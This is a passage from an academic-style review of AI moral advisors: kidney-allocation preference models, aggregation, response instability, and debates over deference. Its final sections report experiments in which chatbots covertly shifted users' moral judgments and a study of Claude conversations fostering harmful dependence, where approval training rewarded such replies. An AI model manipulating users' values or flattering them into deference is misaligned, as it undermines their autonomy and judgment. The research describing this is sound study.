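Research on the death penalty gives some idea of how safe that assumption is. In 1972 Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court argued that Americans knew too little about capital punishment to judge it, and that better-informed people would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable." Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this the Marshall hypothesis, model their own correction on it, and say that a 1976 study confirmed it. The wider evidence is mixed. In *Can Information Change Public Opinion?*, students who took a six-week course on the death penalty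 tended to shift as Marshall predicted. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* found that informed people opposed the penalty in some tests but not in others. Knowledge had little effect on people who supported it as retribution, so an average shift would misrepresent them.

Somebody also has to choose the information. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* criticizes earlier studies for assuming that there is one objective set of facts about the death penalty. The same problem would arise with allocating kidneys. An accurate briefing on what happens to children who lose a parent would probably raise the weight people give to dependents, and another accurate briefing on how childless patients feel about coming second might lower it.

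In 2021 the idealizing step was a proposal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg called their experimental suggestions rough and said they had not tested all of them. The closest later evidence comes from interviews by Keswani and colleagues, in which 4 of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature while discussing it. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Others wanted more information and said it might change their decisions. So people's judgments can change when they reflect, but the researchers did not try to predict in which direction. Cousins and colleagues leave open whether their models capture how people actually decide or an idealized version of it.

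In a direct test, researchers would fit models to people's choices, predict how those choices would change after the people learned certain facts, then teach them the facts and check the predictions.

Schaich Borg's slides describe a different approach, a "moral GPS" that was still in development. Users would train and correct their own models when they were calm and had time to think, and the software would later alert them when a decision departed from the model. This relies less on prediction because users approve the corrections themselves. It should work well for the surgeon woken at 3 a.m., who can inspect the model when rested, but users cannot correct for facts they have never learned.

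### Artificial Improved Democracy

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to extend the method to other parts of medicine and to law, business, the military and personal life. In each field, researchers would collect moral problems and their relevant features, build scenarios in which those features conflict, fit a model to each person's judgments and correct the models. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this Artificial Improved Democracy, or AID. It is democratic because it relies on surveys of the public, and improved because it corrects common errors.

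In the Templeton interview, Sinnott-Armstrong gave the modest example of a hospital committee with one hour for ten cases. Its members make provisional decisions in advance, and a model trained on their past decisions gives different answers in two cases. They spend the hour on those two. If they still think the model is wrong, they enter their decision, and the model learns from the correction.

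A more ambitious use concerns informed consent. Cancer patients who join early-phase drug trials often expect far more benefit than they are likely to get. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that AI might help show whether these patients would still take part if they understood the odds. But a doctor can explain the odds to a patient and ask again whether they want to take part. Predicting an informed judgment is most useful when there is no time to inform the person, or too many people to inform.

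The wider plan also depends on how much other fields resemble kidney allocation, where there are few options and a short list of features describes each patient. Freedman and colleagues say that the hybrid method is particularly suited to constrained domains in which it is clear what matters morally. Allocating other scarce medical resources probably qualifies. Decisions about job applications and promotions might too, and Schaich Borg says the group is extending the work to them. Military decisions and decisions in personal life are much less likely to qualify.

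### When most people are wrong

Surveys show what people think is right, and people can be wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that an idealized judgment is only evidence of what is right.

This reply works well for errors that vary from person to person or from one hour to the next. The surgeon's tiredness and his fondness for one patient have little to do with his values, and the predictions of a model trained on hundreds of his calmer choices should mostly be free of their effects.

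The method is much weaker for errors that nearly everyone shares. Sinnott-Armstrong said in an interview that a century ago people in some places accepted marital rape because they regarded wives as property. He agreed that a machine built then would have contained a different morality, and he expects that today's moral views include mistakes too. The method's corrections would not reliably identify them. He defines bias as the influence of a factor that the person judging thinks should have none, so a prejudice that people endorse does not count. In the surveys, it would appear as a morally relevant feature. More information would help if the prejudice rested on a factual mistake, but the death penalty studies suggest that information does little when a view rests on a basic value.

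Shared error also limits how much a matching prediction from the model can reassure the surgeon. He can be more confident that he is not making a slip, but the match is no evidence that his values are sound, because the model learned them from him.

Comparing communities might expose some shared errors. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines that North Carolina counts a criminal record against kidney patients and California does not. He would let both try their policies for some years, and North Carolina might discover that its rule disadvantages black patients. But he says a state that refused kidneys to all African Americans would be "horrendous", and he does not make that verdict depend on a survey of the state's residents.

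## Three disagreements: whose judgment counts, whether it can be measured, and what advice does to people

### When a surgeon and the public disagree

Savulescu and Maslen's advisor and the Duke system are less different than they may seem. The advisor serves one user, and the Duke method also starts from individual models. The Duke researchers combine those models to represent a population only for some uses, such as setting hospital policy.

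Suppose a surgeon must choose between patient A, who would gain more years of life, and patient B, who has two young children. The surgeon's individual model favors A, and a population model of the local public favors B. Savulescu and Maslen's advisor would normally recommend A, because it applies the surgeon's own values. It might still recommend B if the surgeon gave high weight to fulfilling duties and thought doctors have a duty to follow the community's priorities.

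The Duke group's answer depends on the purpose. If the surgeon wants to know whether tiredness has distorted his judgment, he should consult his own model, which favors A. If the hospital is writing a rule for all its surgeons, the population model is more relevant, and it favors B.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue for consulting the public because expert committees often have different values from the community they serve and may miss the public's valid concerns. They add that the public pays for public hospitals, and that a hospital that ignores the public's values may lose the public's support. These are good reasons to give the public a say in the rule, but weaker reasons for a surgeon to set aside his own judgment when the rule leaves the choice to him. Still, a hospital that left every such choice to its surgeons would make a patient's chances depend on who was on call.

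People disagree about which factors should decide who gets a kidney. Most kidney exchanges consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time, but many people told the Duke researchers that transplant centers should also consider dependents, violent crime and behavior that caused the kidney disease. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers.

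Idealizing both models would remove the disagreement only if it came from an error, for instance about how long A would live.

### Combining individual models

A hospital choosing between two patients could count how many individual models favor each one, but that ignores how firmly each person favors a patient. Suppose two people's models favor A with log-odds of 0.2 each, and a third person's model favors B with log-odds of 2. A majority vote selects A, but averaging the log-odds selects B. Averaging isn't clearly better, because log-odds of 2 mean only that the third person would choose B about 88% of the time, and people can choose consistently without caring more than others do.

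With three patients, even standard voting rules can disagree. Suppose 100 individual models rank patients A, B and C as follows:

| Number of models | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If the hospital counts only first choices, A wins. If it eliminates B, who has the fewest first choices, and holds a runoff, C beats A by 60 to 40. If it compares the patients two at a time, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. Even if all 100 people were informed, rational and impartial, the hospital would still have to choose a voting rule.

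A single average also hides disagreement. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, criticized the earlier kidney exchange trial for this. When the trial's algorithm broke a tie between a 30-year-old who rarely drank and an otherwise identical heavy drinker, it always favored the one who rarely drank, although some participants had chosen the heavy drinker. The trial's scores imply that people would choose the heavy drinker about 9% of the time.

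Freedman instead estimated how the weights vary across the population. Each time a new patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a set of weights at random from that distribution, so minority views influenced some of the matches. Matched patients ranked higher, on average, in the sampled preferences, and the total number of matches did not fall. This is a fairly weak test, because Freedman judged the algorithm by the same sampled preferences it was designed to satisfy. The method also makes a patient's chances depend partly on which moral outlook the algorithm happens to draw.

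### How stable the answers are

All these ways of combining models assume that each individual model is a good record of what someone thinks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people give the same answers over time.

Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. In each session they made 60 pairwise comparisons of imaginary kidney patients described by eight features. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that participants would not recognize the repeats.

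Response instability, meaning how often a person answers the same moral question differently at different times, averaged 6% to 20% depending on the comparison. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and higher when the features conflicted more. Someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would depart from their own most common answer about a third of the time, so an instability of 20% is more than halfway to random answering. Surgeons are also most likely to want advice in the difficult cases, where the features conflict more.

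Keswani and colleagues then compared the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with the 147 for whom both were relatively stable. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model made more errors for every group. A hospital that wants to predict one surgeon's judgment should therefore not substitute a population model.

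Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. If someone departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. The Duke group has reported accuracy of about 90% for individual models, which may therefore leave little room for improvement.

Asking people to state their weights, as Savulescu and Maslen propose, does not avoid the problem. Keswani and colleagues report that, of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation, 4 changed their minds as they talked and 6 were unsure of their judgments. A user's stated weight on legality might likewise shift enough from one day to the next to reverse the advisor's recommendation. Researchers could check by asking users to set their weights again a week later.

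### Better models of how people decide

Some of the errors may come from using the wrong kind of model, since half of the people interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules. To address this, Cousins and colleagues built two-stage models that can capture such rules.

The researchers tested the models on two groups of people and on five simulated decision-makers whose rules they had written. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years. The researchers then added random noise to make its choices less predictable.

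| Model | 15 real people | 40 real people | 5 simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic, with weighted features | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage models did better than the logistic models on the simulated choices and recovered the thresholds in them. On real choices they were hardly more accurate. Their main advantage is that a surgeon could see that his model ignores the number of dependents, and object if that is wrong. They help much less with unstable answers, because the researchers still fitted one fixed model to each person's choices.

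The people interviewed were cautious too. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted cautious use, with substantial human oversight.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

When someone's answers change, it is unclear which ones a system should follow. In the study of 404 people, participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, or that practice may have helped them work out what mattered most. If they were tired, their earlier answers are better evidence of what they value, but if practice helped, the later ones are. Both explanations fit the same choices, so we can't tell from the choices alone which is right.

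Even knowing why a judgment changed would not always settle whether the change should count. Under the Duke group's standard of informed, rational and impartial judgment, a change that follows from learning a relevant fact should count, and one caused by exhaustion should not. The answer is less clear if the surgeon gives less weight to dependents after getting to know a childless patient. He may have noticed something he used to neglect, or he may be giving too much weight to one vivid case. Deciding between these explanations requires a view about which influences on moral judgment are good.

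Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and showing people where they have been inconsistent. A rested surgeon could then look at both of his answers and say which one he stands by. This makes his considered judgment the standard, which fits both proposals well. Choosing that standard is still a moral decision for the system's designers, and it favors the surgeon's present outlook over his earlier one.

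### What pairwise comparisons leave out

A person might give a kidney to a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old every time and still object to a rule under which older patients never get one. Questions about two patients give the person no way to express that objection, because it is to the overall pattern. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show mathematically that some priorities of this kind don't affect people's answers to such questions, so asking more of them would not reveal those priorities. Savulescu and Maslen's advisor could also miss them, because it scores the options in one decision at a time. To avoid this, it would have to consider the user's earlier decisions when scoring fairness.

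Flanigan and Si also object to forcing people to choose. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may have no settled answer. If they pick arbitrarily, a researcher may mistake a real moral conflict for carelessness. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. This result supports the Duke group's decision to let participants flip a coin. A coin flip can mean either that the patients seem equal or that the participant is torn, but in the simulations even reports that did not distinguish between the two were useful.

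### Deference and moral skill

Savulescu and Maslen claim that their advisor would strengthen users' autonomy by helping them act on their own values. Critics reply that people who take advice may stop thinking for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish between two ways of learning from someone. You can take a friend's word that it is raining, or you can look where the friend points and see the rain yourself. An "authority machine" gives moral verdicts for users to accept, while an "inspiration machine" gives them questions and considerations to think through.

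Landes and colleagues prefer the second design because it can teach people why an act is wrong, and they can apply that reason to new cases. Someone who has learned only that the act is wrong may not know what to do when the circumstances change. People who always defer may also lose the skill of moral judgment through lack of practice, much as drivers who rely on GPS can lose their sense of direction. If the advisor then stopped working, they would decide no better than before they had it, and perhaps worse.

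They classify Savulescu and Maslen's advisor as an authority machine, partly because users are unlikely to question advice based on values they already hold. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, similarly warn that such an advisor could become an echo chamber for the user's moral views.

Lara proposes a Socratic assistant called SocrAI, which would question users without recommending an option. If the surgeon said that A should get the kidney, SocrAI might ask what evidence he had about A's life expectancy, what he meant by a fair allocation, and whether he had treated similar patients the same way. He would then defend his answer or revise it. SocrAI would also explain what the main ethical theories imply and warn him about conditions, such as fatigue, that could impair his judgment. Lara expects users to learn to reason this way without help, but concedes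 that only people who value self-examination are likely to put up with so much questioning.

The choice between these designs depends largely on what the advisor is for. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motivation to act morally, so an advisor that only improved decisions would not count as moral enhancement. Patients waiting for a kidney have good reason to care more about the decision than about the motivation behind it. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, count accuracy among the goals of good decision-making in clinical ethics. A surgeon with a few minutes to choose has no time for a Socratic dialogue, though he could have one afterward.

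The Duke group's proposed use of its models gives some reason to think fears of lost moral skill are overblown, because the surgeon still gets practice by judging each case before he consults the model. This protection could weaken if he came to expect a second opinion and put less effort into his own judgment.

Savulescu's group has itself moved towards advisors that encourage reflection. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, describes the group's later proposal, iSAGE, a language model fitted to a person's changing values and past choices. It is meant to prompt users to think about the kind of person they want to be. The proposal is theoretical, and Richter notes that there are still few empirical studies of how moral advisors influence people.

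### Experiments on moral advice from chatbots

The few experiments so far show that chatbots can change people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas once more on their own.

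A harmful act would produce a better overall outcome in only half of the dilemmas, so comparing the two halves let the researchers measure separately how far rules and consequences guided people. Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological measure and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological chatbot's effect had partly faded, while the utilitarian chatbot's had not changed significantly.

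A second study with 274 Americans added a control group that used no chatbot, and both chatbots again shifted people in the expected directions. Participants then rated 11 policies on subjects such as abortion, vaccination and gun ownership. A statistical analysis linked the increase in deontological thinking to lower willingness to vote for each of the 11, but found no such link for utilitarian thinking. This is evidence that the deontological chatbot affected support indirectly, by changing people's moral outlook, which is weaker than a direct finding that it reduced support for each policy.

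*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a smaller experiment. Fifty-three people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, with effects of 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, rising to 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. The control chatbot had no effect. Participants did not notice that one chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated the two equally likable and convincing. The increase in the effects after the conversations ended is surprising and should be tested in a larger study.

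None of these chatbots started from the user's values, as Savulescu and Maslen's advisor would, or was trained on the user's own choices. They are closer to Klincewicz's proposed system, which would argue from moral theories. But the results also raise a concern about Socratic assistants. Lyu and colleagues' participants took part in real discussions, heard reasons and made the final judgments themselves, yet they still moved towards the theory they had been randomly assigned. A conversation can therefore feel like independent reflection even when the designer's choices determine where it leads. SocrAI would need testing to show that its questions do not steer users in the same way.

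Ordinary chatbots may influence people less predictably. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four language models' verdicts changed considerably when researchers retold the same moral conflict from a different point of view. A person asking about a quarrel usually tells it from their own side.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Some users let the model make moral judgments for them, and its replies described people they knew as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, meaning that they could seriously distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers could usually see only the potential for harm, because they did not know what users did afterwards. In a separate set of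 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Developers who train an advisor to maximize user approval could therefore encourage the deference that Landes and colleagues fear.

If advice changes people's judgments, it also makes those judgments harder to measure. Both proposals involve systems that keep learning from their users, so either system could treat the effects of its own advice as evidence of what the user values. A hospital committee could reduce this problem by training its model only on the decisions members record before they see the model's answers. Advice they had taken in earlier cases could still influence those decisions, and the experiments suggest this influence can last for weeks.
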